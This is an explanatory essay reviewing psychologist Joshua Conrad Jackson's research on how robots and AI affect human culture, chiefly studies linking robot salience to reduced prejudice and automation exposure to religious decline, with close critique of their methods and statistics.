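# Joshua Conrad Jackson on how automation changes culture

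## Jackson's approach: culture as something people learn from each other

Joshua Conrad Jackson is a psychologist who studies how people's minds change as their societies change. He joined Harvard's psychology department in July 2026 from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. His Harvard University profile, *Joshua Conrad Jackson*, lists interests that include both the formation of early states and the modern spread of robots and social media. He studies how each affects people's morals, emotions, and religious or secular beliefs. Many of these questions concern people long dead, or populations too large to bring into a laboratory, so he uses other methods alongside experiments. The University of Chicago's *Joshua Conrad Jackson* describes these methods as computer analysis of language, statistics on anthropologists' records of different cultures, and agent-based models, which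 simulate many interacting individuals.

Since 2020, Jackson and various co-authors have published papers on automation, by which they mean both robots and artificial intelligence. In *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (2023), Jackson, Yam and colleagues justify the work by pointing out that many researchers have studied automation's effects on unemployment, income inequality and trade, but far fewer have studied its effects on culture. *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*, also published by Jackson, Yam and colleagues in 2023, makes the same point and adds politics to the list of well-studied effects.

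The complaint is fair in a narrow sense. Many psychologists had already studied what people think of machines, such as when they trust an algorithm over a trained expert. Far fewer had studied whether living among machines changes what people think about other things, including God and their neighbours.

### Dual inheritance

To explain how machines could have that effect, Jackson draws on the study of cultural evolution, which asks how beliefs and practices spread, persist or die out as people learn them from one another. He subscribes to a version called dual inheritance, which holds that people inherit both genes and culture, and that both shape what they believe and do. People get their genes from two parents but can learn culture from anyone they watch or listen to. Culture also accumulates, so each generation starts with knowledge and skills that earlier ones took centuries to work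 out. On this view, that accumulation is a large part of why humans can live almost anywhere. But because people rely so heavily on what others know, they have to be selective, and dual-inheritance theorists hold that humans have evolved biases about what they learn and from whom.

On this view, some people may inherit a psychological make-up that inclines them to believe in gods, and people also learn about gods from parents, peers and the rest of their society. The evidence for a genetic inclination is mixed. Researchers have proposed that intuitive thinking, skill at imagining other minds, or fear of death predisposes people to religion, but large studies have failed to support several of these ideas. A mechanism that all humans share also cannot explain why some people are much more religious than others. In surveys between 2006 and 2019, an average of 18% of Danes and 98% of Indonesians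 said that religion was an important part of their daily life.

Religion has also changed too quickly in recent decades for genes to explain it. *The New Science of Religious Change*, a 2021 review by Jackson, Caluori and colleagues, cites the World Values Survey, in which about 2% of American respondents counted as atheists in the early 1980s and about 22% in the wave that ended in 2020. So although dual inheritance theory covers both genetic and cultural inheritance, Jackson explains modern religious change almost entirely by cultural inheritance.

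### What people learn, and from whom

Among researchers who think that religion spreads by learning, some study how a belief's content helps it spread, while others study the context in which people encounter the belief, above all the person who teaches it.

An early and popular idea about content was the minimally counterintuitive hypothesis. It holds that people best remember supernatural beings who break some ordinary expectations and respect the rest. For example, a god may defy physics by walking on water, defy biology by living forever, or read minds. According to the hypothesis, beings who break none or all of these expectations are forgettable. Critics have objected that the supporting experiments did not separate oddness from other traits that might make gods memorable, such as stirring emotions, bearing on survival, and being able to threaten or prolong believers' lives.

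Two further objections would stand even if the experiments were perfect. The "Mickey Mouse problem" is that a theory of which beings people remember does not explain which beings they worship. Mickey Mouse, a mouse who talks and wears trousers, has about the right amount of strangeness to be memorable, and nearly everyone remembers him, but nobody prays to him. The "Zeus problem" is that the theory does not explain why people worship a being in one time and place but not in another. Zeus once had devoted worshippers, and they are gone even though the stories about him have survived more or less intact, so the content of the stories cannot explain the change.

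The best-known account of context comes from Joseph Henrich, a theorist of cultural evolution. His standard example is a person who says that a blue mushroom is safe to eat. A liar could say this as easily as an honest person. But if the speaker then eats the mushroom, onlookers can infer that the speaker means it, because someone who secretly thought it poisonous would be risking death. This gives them a better reason to believe the claim too.

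Henrich calls this a credibility-enhancing display (CRED), an act that would demand too much sacrifice from someone who did not believe what they professed. Possible religious examples include frequent prayer, fasting, rules about food, gifts of money and the celibacy of priests. Other researchers call much the same behaviour "honest signals". Bad conduct can have the opposite effect, and some researchers think the scandals in the Catholic Church undermined credibility and drove people away.

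The comparison with the mushroom makes religious displays seem a little more convincing than they are. A display is evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can be wrong. With a mushroom, the onlooker can also wait until evening and see how the eater feels. A priest's celibacy shows only that the priest believes, so the onlooker has to take the truth of the belief on trust. This may be why the teacher's character matters so much in religion.

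Surveys support the idea fairly well. In the paper on robot preachers, Jackson and colleagues cite Lanman and Buhrmester, who found that childhood exposure to credible believers predicted how religious people were as adults. Gervais and colleagues found that exposure to CREDs was a better predictor of who would leave religion than analytic thinking or an insecure life. Langston and colleagues found that, among people who had left religion, those who had seen more CREDs as children had stayed religious for longer.

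Jackson and his co-authors acknowledge that all of this evidence has the same weakness. Parents who fast and give money also tend to run religious households, where a child picks up the faith early and feels some pressure to keep it. With a survey, it is hard to separate the effect of the parents' credibility from the effect of the household. Researchers could separate them with an experiment, but few congregations would let a psychologist make their priest less credible. That is a good part of why robot preachers interest experimenters.

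### Why the theory needs both

Credibility largely solves the two puzzles. No adult fasts for Mickey Mouse, and hardly anyone now sacrifices an ox to Zeus, so children do not see people they trust give up anything for either. But credibility does not explain why adults would start making such sacrifices. A display can pass a commitment on, but someone must first have the commitment and a reason to keep it up.

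For that reason, research on content has moved from what makes gods memorable to what makes them useful. Swan and Halberstadt compared gods who have worshippers today with beings they classed as fictional, including Mickey Mouse and Zeus. People credited the worshipped gods with more superhuman powers, especially helpful mental powers. Purzycki and McNamara have argued that gods usually have jobs in their communities, such as managing resources or enforcing norms, and that these jobs make them worth worshipping.

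This explains the case of Mickey Mouse fairly well, since he won't solve anyone's problems. It is less convincing for Zeus. People who rate his powers today don't believe in him, and ancient Greeks would presumably have rated him higher. Today's raters may think Zeus unhelpful because he lost his worshippers, whereas the theory requires that he lost them because they thought him unhelpful.

Jackson and his co-authors combine content and context in a loop. People turn to gods partly for practical help, such as a cure, a harvest or money, and Jackson and his colleagues call this use the instrumental value of religion. People ask for this help by praying, attending services and making offerings. Those acts are also CREDs, and children who see them are more likely to grow up to believe and to ask for help themselves. The loop can weaken if people come to need less from their gods or if the displays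 they see stop convincing them.

### Punitive gods and pilots' checklists

Robots are a small part of this programme. In the 2021 review, Jackson and colleagues examine two ancient religious changes, the rise of gods who punish and the rise of frequent, calm, repetitive rituals, and two modern ones, the growth of atheism and the move to nontraditional faiths. For each, they want to explain both what a belief does for a group and why an individual would adopt it. They illustrate the difference with spices, which people add to food because they taste good, though the habit might last because spices kill microbes.

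Belief in punitive gods shows why both levels matter. Over the last 12,000 years, people have increasingly believed in powerful gods who watch human conduct and punish wrongdoing. A common explanation is that large societies need strangers to cooperate, and fear of such gods helps. But believing in a wrathful god does not make an individual richer or safer, so the benefit to the group does not explain why individuals adopt the belief. Jackson proposes that the belief appeals to people in "tight" cultures, which have strict norms and strong punishments for breaking them. People in these cultures want to see rule-breakers punished, and a punitive god does some of the punishing. Wars and natural disasters tend to make cultures tighter. Consistent with this proposal, several studies have found the most punitive beliefs in regions with many natural disasters, and in experiments, Christians saw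 God as more punitive after being prompted to think about cultural tightness.

Experiments support the account of the individual, but the account of the group is less certain because researchers still disagree about whether belief in these gods arose before or after the first empires. If it arose afterwards, it cannot have helped to build them.

Rituals follow a similar pattern. An analysis of 645 rituals in 74 cultures found that large, settled farming communities favoured frequent rituals with little excitement. Smaller and more mobile groups favoured rare, intense ones, like the Mawé ritual in which young men put their hands into gloves full of bullet ants. One explanation is that routine prayers help strangers in a large society recognise each other as members of the same group. Another is that repetition calms people, whatever the size of their society. The review suggests that both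 may be true.

In 2025 Jackson and Helena Miton of Stanford published a paper on technology in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. In a post summarizing it, Jackson (2025) wrote that earlier theories focus on how people develop complex technologies, such as jet engines, and neglect the cultural inventions, such as the pilot's checklist, that let people operate them.

*How Technology Can Evolve Without Overwhelming Our Brainpower* (Harrison, 2025) retells the origin of the checklist. In October 1935 Boeing entered a new bomber, the Flying Fortress, in a US Army competition. With an experienced test pilot at the controls, it took off, climbed 300 metres, stalled and crashed, killing him and another member of the crew. The pilot had too many operations to remember at once, though the plane itself had no fault. One newspaper called it "too much airplane for one man to fly." The Army then gave pilots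 an index card listing the steps for take-off, flight and landing, and pilots with the card went on to fly the bomber 1.8 million miles without an accident.

Miton and Jackson treat the card as one of many inventions that spread mental work across people and objects. The Jacquard loom of the early nineteenth century is another, since its punch cards held patterns that weavers would otherwise have had to memorise. The drawback of spreading the work is that specialists then have to coordinate, and other inventions, such as managers, exist to make this easier. Google tried to do without middle managers in 2002, but brought them back after programmers began taking questions about their duties and their quarrels to Larry Page, one of the company's founders.

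Miton and Jackson argue that such inventions also drive technology forward. Checklists and simpler controls made flying safer, and safety attracted money for more advanced aircraft. Their argument is plausible, but the evidence is still preliminary and relies on well-chosen cases. Miton told Harrison that the spreading of mental work is easy to describe at length but hard to measure in a way that allows comparison.

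In the story of the checklist, a new machine creates a difficulty and people invent a custom to cope with it. In Jackson's papers on automation, machines change attitudes that have no obvious connection with operating them. Some of these papers depend on his theory of culture more than others. In the 2020 paper on prejudice, Jackson argues that robots can make human groups seem more alike, and so soften people's feelings about outgroups, the people they see as belonging to a group other than their own. That argument is based on the social psychology of groups and doesn't require a theory of how beliefs pass from one person to another.

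The two papers from 2023 draw much more on cultural evolution. The study of religious decline builds on the content of belief. In it, Jackson and colleagues claim that automation can weaken the need for religion by offering help that people used to seek from gods. The study of robot preachers builds on context. There they claim that machines lack the credibility to pass on belief, since celibacy is not evidence of belief in a robot that cannot feel it as a sacrifice.

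## Robot workers and prejudice: the 2020 paper

Jackson's earliest paper on automation is about how people will treat one another as robots take over more of their work. He wrote it as a doctoral student at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, with Kurt Gray, a psychologist there, and Noah Castelo, a marketing researcher at the University of Alberta.

### Two predictions

Realistic group conflict theory holds that groups become hostile when they compete for something scarce. If robots take jobs, workers have to compete harder for the jobs that remain, and the theory predicts that many will become hostile to immigrants and minorities. Some historical evidence supports this prediction. In *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) cite research on the Industrial Revolution, which increased ethnic and class hostility in Europe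 and the United States. They also cite the outsourcing of American jobs to India and China, which led to prejudice against Asians.

The common ingroup identity model suggests the opposite. People treat members of their own group better than outsiders, even when an experimenter has formed the groups by tossing a coin. But everyone belongs to many groups, from a family to the human species, and thinks of different ones at different times. According to the model, when people think of a larger group that includes both sides, they start to see "them" as part of "us". In one study, roommates of different ethnicities were more likely to become friends if they thought of themselves as sharing a human identity.

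Jackson and his co-authors propose that robots can provide the outsiders that humanity as a group normally lacks. Compared with a robot, a Christian and a Muslim have a good deal in common, including bodies of flesh and blood. The authors define panhumanism as a sense of closeness with all human beings, whatever their race, religion or country. They predict that robot salience, or how much robots are on a person's mind, will increase panhumanism and so reduce prejudice.

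Both theories could be right, because the same person can compete for work, as in conflict theory, and think about robots, as in the identity model.

### A survey and two articles

Jackson and colleagues report six studies with a total of 3,312 participants, although the samples they analysed add up to 3,022. They recruited participants for at least three of the studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

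In Study 1, 181 people rated how anxious they felt about robots and about four outgroups: immigrants and people of a different race, religion or sexual orientation. They also said whether they would refuse to live near members of these groups, and how strongly they agreed with claims about them, for example that immigrants don't try hard enough. People who were more anxious about robots scored slightly lower on all three measures of prejudice, with correlations between −0.16 and −0.25.

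Some people give high ratings to everything, which alone could produce the opposite result. To remove such habits, the researchers centred the answers, subtracting each person's own average, before running regressions that controlled for age, gender and conservatism. This common procedure can make a correlation negative when the original one was not. Suppose that Anna rates her anxiety about robots at 2 and about immigrants at 1, while Ben rates his at 6 and 7. Ben is more anxious about both. But Anna's average is 1.5 and Ben's is 6.5, so after centring, Anna scores +0.5 for robots and −0.5 for immigrants, and Ben scores −0.5 and +0.5. Anna now appears more anxious than Ben about robots and less anxious about immigrants.

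If the researchers had centred the five anxiety ratings on the average of those five alone, each person's centred ratings would add up to zero, and robot anxiety would have a correlation of exactly −1 with average outgroup anxiety. The regression gave a standardised coefficient of only −0.17, so they cannot have done this. Averaging over a longer list of questions would weaken the distortion but might not remove it. Study 1 is weak evidence because centring may have distorted its result, and Jackson and colleagues do not specify which answers they averaged or whether they also centred the answers behind the simple correlations.

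In the Study 2 experiment, 323 people read one of two articles. One described robots taking more and more human jobs, and the other described automation as largely a myth. People who read about the rise of robots felt anxious about an average of 12% of the four outgroups, compared with 17% for the other readers. They also rejected fewer of the four groups as neighbours (0.38 compared with 0.59 on average). Both differences were barely statistically significant, and the difference in resentment of immigrants was not significant.

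As the researchers acknowledge, Study 2 had no neutral group. The reassuring article may have made its readers more prejudiced while the alarming one had no effect. The researchers also dropped 75 people who misremembered what they had read. If one article was easier to remember, the remaining participants in each group may have differed for reasons unrelated to robots.

### Robots as in-laws and colleagues

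Study 3 used a subtler prompt. On a scale from 1 to 100, 599 people rated how they would feel about members of the four outgroups in five roles: marrying their child, managing their company, serving as a politician, treating them in a high-risk operation and commanding the military. Some participants rated only these human groups. Others also rated "an advanced humanoid robot" for each role, and knew from the start that they would. This second group rated the human outgroups 7.7 points higher on average than the first group did.

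The researchers preregistered the study, publicly recording their design and predictions in advance, and the result is very unlikely to be due to chance. Its meaning is less clear, because imagining a robot as a son-in-law can change how participants use the rating scale. Someone who would have given a Muslim son-in-law a 60 might now give him a 68 because they save the lowest ratings for the robot, even if they feel the same about Muslims as before. Jackson could reply that this is the effect he proposed, that robots make differences between humans look small. But this would still be far less than a change in how people treat Muslims.

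Participants in Study 3 were asked only about outgroups. It would have helped to ask about their own group as well, because if thinking about a robot raises the ratings of all humans equally, the gap between ingroup and outgroup stays the same.

Study 4 is better in this respect. Its 729 participants imagined being the treasurer of a future community with $3,000 to hand out in bonuses. They saw the photographs and job titles of 30 workers, one at a time, and gave each worker between $0 and $200. In one version, the workers were ten White, ten Black and ten Asian people. In the other, robots lived and worked beside the humans and made up about a quarter of the workers each participant saw.

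When all the workers were human, participants gave Black workers an average of $4.67 less than White workers. When some were robots, the gap was $1.29, which was not significantly different from zero. The difference between the two gaps was significant (p = 0.02). The gap for Asian workers fell from $2.58 to $1.18, but that drop could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32). The researchers also analyzed White participants alone, after finding that 185 participants were not White. Among White participants, the gap between White workers and all minority workers fell from $4.37 to $1.50 (p = 0.04).

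This is probably the best evidence in the paper, because giving every human a higher bonus would not close a gap between two groups of humans. But the effect is small and the money was imaginary. An equal split would have given everyone $100, so even the original gap between Black and White workers was less than 5% of a typical bonus. The estimate for the community with robots is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from $3.45 against Black workers to $0.86 in their favour, so a fair amount of discrimination may have remained.

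### Does panhumanism explain the effect?

In Study 5, 583 people wrote a few sentences about a time when they were very anxious, what they had for breakfast, or the growing robot workforce. They then sorted 13 labels into two boxes. The labels included Muslims, immigrants, Christians, right-wing extremists and "you". The more groups people put in the box with "you", the higher their panhumanism score.

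People who wrote about robots included one more group on average, and people who included more groups were less prejudiced. But the people who wrote about robots were no less prejudiced than the rest on any of the three measures. Jackson and colleagues suggest that this was due to chance, or that the sorting task was so absorbing that it wiped out the effect of the writing.

The researchers nonetheless conclude that robot salience reduced prejudice through panhumanism, because the "indirect effects" were significant. An indirect effect is the effect of the writing on panhumanism multiplied by the link between panhumanism and prejudice. The researchers could randomly assign the writing topics but not panhumanism. People who put Muslims and immigrants in the same box as "you" were probably less prejudiced to begin with. Getting other people to add a group to the box may not change how they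 feel about anyone, and Study 5 shows no sign that it did.

Study 6 was more successful. It had 607 participants, including many Black and Hispanic Americans, and used an established measure of panhumanism. From pairs of circles labelled "You" and "Humanity" that overlapped to different degrees, participants chose the pair that best described them. Those who had read a short text about robots chose circles with more overlap. They also rated outgroups 5.2 points higher on the scales from Study 3. These effects did not differ significantly between White, Black and Hispanic participants.

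Participants in Study 6 did not rate robots, which makes it less likely that the result in Study 3 only reflected how people used the scale. However, the text about robots mentioned that they might soon marry people and run for office, then asked participants to consider how they might feel about other humans, which comes close to giving away the hypothesis.

Jackson and colleagues write that panhumanism "fully mediated" the improvement, because the part it did not explain fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). But multiplying their coefficients shows that panhumanism accounts for only about 2 of the 5.2 points. The other 3 may be partly noise, or may come from people giving the answer the text seemed to suggest.

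When the researchers pooled their studies, they estimated that robot salience reduces prejudice by about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = −0.26). About 57% of the time, a random person who had been thinking about robots would be less prejudiced than a random person who had not. That is a respectable effect for a few minutes of reading or writing. But participants answered questions almost immediately afterwards. The paper reports no later follow-up, and people who work with robots for years may get used to them.

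### The 37 countries

Another result in the same paper points the other way. Across 37 countries, those that automated fastest over 42 years also saw larger increases in explicit prejudice towards outgroups. Rising unemployment partly explained the link, as conflict theory would predict. This comparison cannot show that robots caused the prejudice, since countries that automate quickly may differ from others in many ways. But unlike the experiments, it covers real automation over a long period.

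The authors offer two possible explanations for the conflict. One is that people think about automation in different ways. They may see a humanoid robot in a factory as a member of another group, which makes humans seem more alike, but see a self-checkout counter as an economic change, which makes them think about competition for jobs. The other is that workers differ in whether they know that robots took their jobs. Those who know may feel closer to other humans, while those who don't may blame immigrants.

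No published experiment seems to have tested the first explanation directly, such as by blaming the same job losses on humanoid robots or on faceless machines. There is more evidence on awareness, and most of it is discouraging. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) describes three studies by Baobao Zhang, a political scientist then at MIT. She gave people evidence that automation threatened jobs far more than immigration or trade did, but their views on immigration and trade did not change. If people were hostile to immigrants mainly because they misunderstood where the jobs had gone, this information should have made them less hostile.

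*Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (2020), by Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz of Northwestern University, covers 12 studies and 31,581 people. Seven of the studies used American and European data from 1986 to 2017. People who thought automation was more harmful to workers also viewed immigrants more negatively, even after the researchers accounted for political ideology and worries about other threats to jobs.

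Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?* describes their final experiment, in which participants decided whom a company should lay off. Some read that the company was restructuring, and others that it was adopting technology to do human tasks. Those who read about the technology laid off a larger share of immigrants. This is hard to reconcile with the awareness explanation, because they knew why the jobs were disappearing. It is still compatible with the idea that robots have to look like a group, since the scenario was about new technology in general.

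Antti Kaihovaara and his co-author Im found that the risk of losing a job to automation had a far stronger effect on attitudes to migration than the risk of losing it to offshoring, according to *Jobs at risk?*, a page from the Institute for the Future of Work. This makes more sense if economic insecurity makes people hostile to migrants whatever its source. If people instead blamed whoever got their job, we would expect offshoring to have the stronger effect, because only offshoring gives the job to foreigners.

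### Later studies of robots and AI

The closest thing to a replication is a study from China, *Perceived Robot Threats Reduce Pro-Social Tendencies* (Xu, Zhang and Yu, 2025), which adapted the two articles from Jackson's Study 2 and showed them to 400 people. Those who read that robots would take human jobs were less willing to help members of an outgroup, but no less willing to help members of their own group. In another experiment in the paper, 270 people wrote about robots either as a threat or as helpers. Those who wrote about threats scored 4.86 out of 7 on willingness to help others, while those who wrote about helpers scored 5.11. Worry about humanity's future, rather than panhumanism, explained the difference.

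Xu and colleagues suggest that robots may bring people together only when the threat from them is not obvious. This does not fit Jackson's Study 2 very well, because his participants also read that robots were taking jobs, and they became more tolerant. The results may differ because Jackson's team studied prejudice and Xu's studied helping, or because people in China and the United States react differently. The writing experiment is a poor test of robot salience, since everyone in it was thinking about robots and only the threat varied, but the experiment with the articles is a real problem for Jackson's account.

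Some survey evidence supports an AI version of Jackson's idea. Wang and Peng (2023), in *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind*, asked 806 Chinese adults about their use of AI. People with more hands-on experience that required some understanding of how AI works identified more with humankind (r = 0.30), but more frequent use of simple AI products was not associated with stronger identification. The belief that AI is humanlike and close to matching human abilities statistically accounted for part of the link with hands-on experience, which fits Jackson's suggestion that automation unites people when they see it as another group.

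However, Wang and Peng did not measure prejudice, and their surveys cannot show that using AI changed anyone's identity. About 30% of the 806 participants specialised in AI-related fields. The researchers also collected much of their data in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and people may not see today's chatbots as a group.

People sometimes treat robots as outsiders, but not always. In *Anti Robot Speciesism*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) offer further evidence of this bias, arguing that people deny human capabilities to humanlike robots in order to favour their own species. But in experiments described in *Our Robots, Our Team*, participants gave supposedly painful blasts of noise to humans on the opposing team to spare robots on their own. Workers who share a factory with robots might feel more loyal to those robots than to the humans at a rival firm.

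Making robots more humanlike could also backfire. PsyPost reports on experiments that linked seeing social and emotional abilities in AI to treating real people worse. This finding is awkward for Jackson's account, which suggests that humanoid robots should be especially good at bringing humans together.

### What the authors told the press

Jackson, Castelo and Gray presented their findings in an essay that the Los Angeles Times published on 1 January 2020 and the University of Alberta reprinted. It begins with a warning from Andrew Yang, then a Democratic presidential candidate, that self-driving cars could put truck drivers out of work and cause riots. The authors concede that history and their own data on 37 countries give some reason to agree with him. They then suggest, citing their experiments, that people might be less hostile if they knew more about the rise of robots. In the academic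 paper, they left the role of awareness to future research, which was wiser because the experiments did not study people who had lost their jobs.

The essay also gets some details wrong. It mentions seven experiments, whereas the paper has six studies, one of them a survey. It describes bias against Black and Latino workers in the bonus game, but the minority workers in the paper were Black and Asian.

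The essay ends by comparing robots to the aliens in the film *Independence Day*, whose attack makes the people of Earth put aside their differences. The comparison is vivid but a little misleading, because the people in the film unite against a threat, while the authors say earlier that robots can reduce prejudice without seeming like one. If Xu and colleagues are right, seeing robots as a threat is what is most likely to do harm.

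VICE's *Having Robot Co-Workers Will Make Us Less Racist, Researchers Think* was more sceptical. Enakshi Dua, a sociologist at York University who specialises in race, objected that racism has a lot to do with implicit bias, and that the research did not show how people would work through it. She is right that the studies measured only what people said and how they divided imaginary money. She also worried that online surveys miss people without access to technology. That is less of a problem for the comparisons within each experiment than for applying the results to other people, including the workers robots are most likely to replace.

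Castelo told VICE that robots "certainly aren't going to get rid of racism altogether". He added that robots can reduce prejudice only if people are aware that humanoids are replacing human workers. Replacing supermarket cashiers with self-checkout counters does not meet this demanding condition.

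## Automation and the decline of religion: the 2023 study

The share of Americans with no religion rose from 3% in 1948 to only 10% in 2005, then doubled by 2020. Meanwhile, many other countries stayed devout, and some became more so. In their 2023 study, Jackson and colleagues argue that robots and AI help explain why religion has declined faster in this century, and why it has declined only in some places.

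### From fewer prayers to less faith

The argument starts from the instrumental value of religion. Christians, for example, pray more when they are ill or short of money. If automation seems able to meet such needs, people have fewer reasons to pray or attend services. The people around them then see fewer displays of devotion and may lose some of their own faith. Those who pray less may also come to believe less, since people partly infer their beliefs from their actions.

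Automation may weaken religion without anyone deciding that a machine is better than God. A farmer with good forecasts and an irrigation system, for example, may have fewer occasions to pray for rain.

A century ago, the sociologist Max Weber made a related prediction that science would lead to the "disenchantment of the world" by replacing supernatural explanations with rational ones. Scholars of religion have largely rejected this prediction, because religion survived the Industrial Revolution and people often hold both kinds of explanation at once. Jackson's argument avoids part of this objection because it is about help rather than explanation. Medicine and electricity also help people and did not weaken religion, but Jackson argues that automation differs because people see AI as almost supernatural. He and his colleagues cite research in which people associated robots and AI more with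 gods than with humans.

Jackson's argument is closer to the existential security theory of Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart, which holds that people become less religious as wealth and stability free them from worries about survival. Automation can also make people wealthier and safer, but Jackson expects it to matter even between two equally wealthy places if people in one have more contact with machines that seem able to solve their problems. This is why his studies adjust for income and for other kinds of technology.

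### Robots in 68 countries and 110 American cities

For Study 1, the researchers used Gallup surveys in which about 2 million people in 68 countries said whether religion was an important part of their daily life. They compared the answers with the number of industrial robots in each country from 2006 to 2019. In countries with many robots (one standard deviation above average), religiosity fell by about 3% per decade. In countries with few robots (one standard deviation below), it barely changed, rising by 0.1%.

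The researchers adjusted for population, GDP per person, mobile phones, access to electricity, and attitudes towards personal choices such as divorce and abortion. They also tried leaving out Muslim-majority countries, accounting for continent, and letting every control variable affect the pace of religious change. The link between robots and religious decline held each time. Attitudes towards personal choice strongly predicted how religious a country was, but neither they nor wealth predicted how fast its religiosity changed. This is a point in Jackson's favour, because rival theories emphasise wealth and values. However, data on these attitudes existed for only 49 of the countries.

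Study 2 covers 110 metropolitan areas in the United States, which differ less in religion and technology than countries do. Religiosity fell by about 3% per decade in the areas where the number of robots grew fastest, and did not clearly change in the areas where the number of robots grew slowest. Income, population and how often people moved house did not explain this difference.

Industrial robots are an odd way to test the theory, though. They are mostly programmable arms in factories, and few people outside those factories ever see one. Jackson and colleagues themselves expect automation that resembles an assembly line to do less to convince people that machines can improve their lives. Yet they found much the same pattern when they counted only robots in mining or agriculture. The number of robots is probably a proxy for something else about these economies. It could be AI, which countries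 with many robots also use more, or some feature of advanced economies that GDP and phone subscriptions don't measure.

The comparisons also do not show which change came first. In an exploratory analysis of American Google searches from 2011 to 2020, the researchers found that rising interest in AI preceded falling interest in prayer by about ten months, but that rising interest in prayer also preceded falling interest in AI by about seven months.

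### Programmers in New Zealand

Study 3 follows individuals, using a survey that repeatedly asked New Zealanders between 2009 and 2020 about their jobs and whether they believed in God. In total, 69,021 people took part at least once. People whose jobs had AI exposure one standard deviation higher had 45% lower odds of believing in God (odds ratio 0.55).

Jackson and colleagues write that people with the higher exposure were "45% less likely" to believe, and both Chicago Booth Review's *Where AI Thrives, Religion May Struggle* and Big Think's *A surprising explanation for the global decline of religion* repeat the figure. But 45% is the reduction in the odds of believing, which is larger than the reduction in probability. For example, if a person with average exposure has a 50% chance of believing, the odds are 1 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.55 gives 0.55 to 1, which is a probability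 of 0.55/1.55, or about 35%. A person with the higher exposure would therefore be about 29% less likely to believe.

A second model, which separates differences between people from changes in the same person, shows a much smaller association. The odds ratio for changes in the same person is 0.98, which would take someone from a 50% chance of believing to about 49.5%.

The first model combines differences between people with changes within each person, so its result could be large because people who don't believe in God are more likely to become programmers. The second compares people with their own average over time, so a lasting trait, such as having had secular parents, cannot produce the result. The second model is therefore better evidence that AI exposure changes belief, but it also suggests that the change is tiny. It covers only the 5,542 people who answered at least six rounds of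 the survey. It is also unclear from the paper whether this model adjusted for the year. If it did not, the link could exist only because belief was falling while programming jobs were becoming more common.

The measure of exposure is weak too. The researchers matched each job to an American database of occupations and used its rating of how important programming is to the job, rather than asking anyone about AI. A web developer in 2009 who had never used AI would count as highly exposed, while a radiologist who used AI every day to read scans would probably count as barely exposed. Because the rating belongs to the job, a person's exposure changes only when they change jobs.

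The researchers adjusted for the importance of biology, chemistry, mathematics and medicine in each job to make sure that they were not just measuring contact with science. They also adjusted for age, gender, income and political views. The link with programming remained, and people in medical jobs were more likely to believe in God. Science in general is therefore unlikely to explain the link, but programmers may still differ from other people in ways that have nothing to do with AI, including whom they work with.

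Belief was more closely related to the job people had held two rounds earlier than to their current one. Jackson and colleagues suggest that AI exposure may continue to weaken faith after someone has left the job. But this analysis did not adjust for people's earlier beliefs, so the same result could come from people who were atheists all along. The researchers planned another model that might have helped show whether the exposure or the disbelief came first, but they could not get it to produce a solution.

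Even if the effect is real, it cannot account for much of New Zealand's religious decline. Belief in God among respondents fell from 61% in the second round to 41% in the eleventh. Over the same rounds, the average importance of programming in their jobs rose from about 13 to about 15 on a 100-point scale. The odds ratio was only 0.98 for a whole standard deviation, so a two-point rise would explain almost none of the fall in belief. AI may have affected people outside work, but Study 3 did not measure that.

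### Employees in Indonesia

Study 4 followed 238 employees of a food manufacturer in Indonesia, most of them Muslim, while the company was introducing AI. In the first week, they reported how often they used AI and answered questions about their religion. A week later, they rated how important God, prayer and their religious community had been to them lately, and reported how often they had prayed, read scripture and attended services.

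Employees who used AI more were less religious a week later (r = −0.24). The link remained after the researchers adjusted for employees' first-week answers about religion, and they took this as evidence of decline. But they asked different questions in the two weeks, so they could not measure whether anyone had become less religious. The adjustment probably did little, because the first week's answers barely predicted the second week's. The employees who used AI more may have been less religious from the start.

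The researchers argue that the company assigned AI work to its employees, who therefore did not choose it. However, one of the three questions about AI use was about how often employees had started an interaction with AI, and another covered informal use. Employees presumably had some choice about both.

Study 4 also provides a rough test of the middle step in Jackson's argument, that people first pray less and then lose faith. If they do, AI use should be more strongly linked to religious behaviour than to the importance of religion. The link with behaviour was weaker (−0.17, compared with −0.27), although that difference could easily be due to chance.

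### ChatGPT and the breathing of plants

In Study 5, the only experiment of the five studies, the researchers randomly assigned 1,371 people to read three paragraphs about advances in either AI or science. The AI paragraphs described ChatGPT, artificial X-ray images that can fool medical experts, and farm equipment that shares data and adjusts itself. The science paragraphs described a brain area involved in sign language, a link between vitamin D and fewer skin cancers, and how grasses develop the pores they breathe through. After each paragraph, participants rated on a seven-point scale whether reading it strengthened their religious conviction and made them feel closer to God.

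Participants who read about AI gave ratings 0.71 points lower, after adjusting for how impressive and technologically sophisticated they found the advances. Without these adjustments, the gap was 0.43 points, about 40% smaller, though Jackson and colleagues call the results "virtually identical" either way. The smaller gap is still very unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the effect came from religious participants.

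It is less clear that AI lowered anyone's conviction. The study had no neutral group, so the science paragraphs may have raised conviction while the AI paragraphs did nothing. This seems quite likely, since many believers see God's work in the human body and in plants, but probably fewer see it in a networked sprinkler. The questions leave the same doubt, because people who disagree that a paragraph strengthened their faith may mean only that it had no effect.

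The researchers explain the difference by arguing that people see AI as operating outside the laws of nature, as God does. Participants did rate the AI advances as weaker examples of discovering or applying those laws, but they may simply have seen ChatGPT as a product rather than a discovery about nature. In a supplementary study, religious people associated mathematics with laws of nature only slightly more than automation and far less than biology, though they presumably don't regard mathematics as supernatural. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that being associated with laws of nature is different from being constrained by them.

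A smaller supplementary experiment has a better comparison. Taiwanese executives attended a seven-hour seminar on AI in Singapore, and the researchers randomly chose some to answer questions before it and others after. Those who answered afterwards agreed more that AI lets humans "break" the laws of nature. They were no less religious on average, but among the very religious, those who answered afterwards thought prayer and attending services were less important at work, though they thought belief in God was just as important. This is roughly what Jackson's argument predicts for the early stage, when people have less use for prayer but still believe. But fewer than 80 executives took part, and a day spent learning to code might make prayer seem out of place at work only briefly.

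### "How" questions and "why" questions

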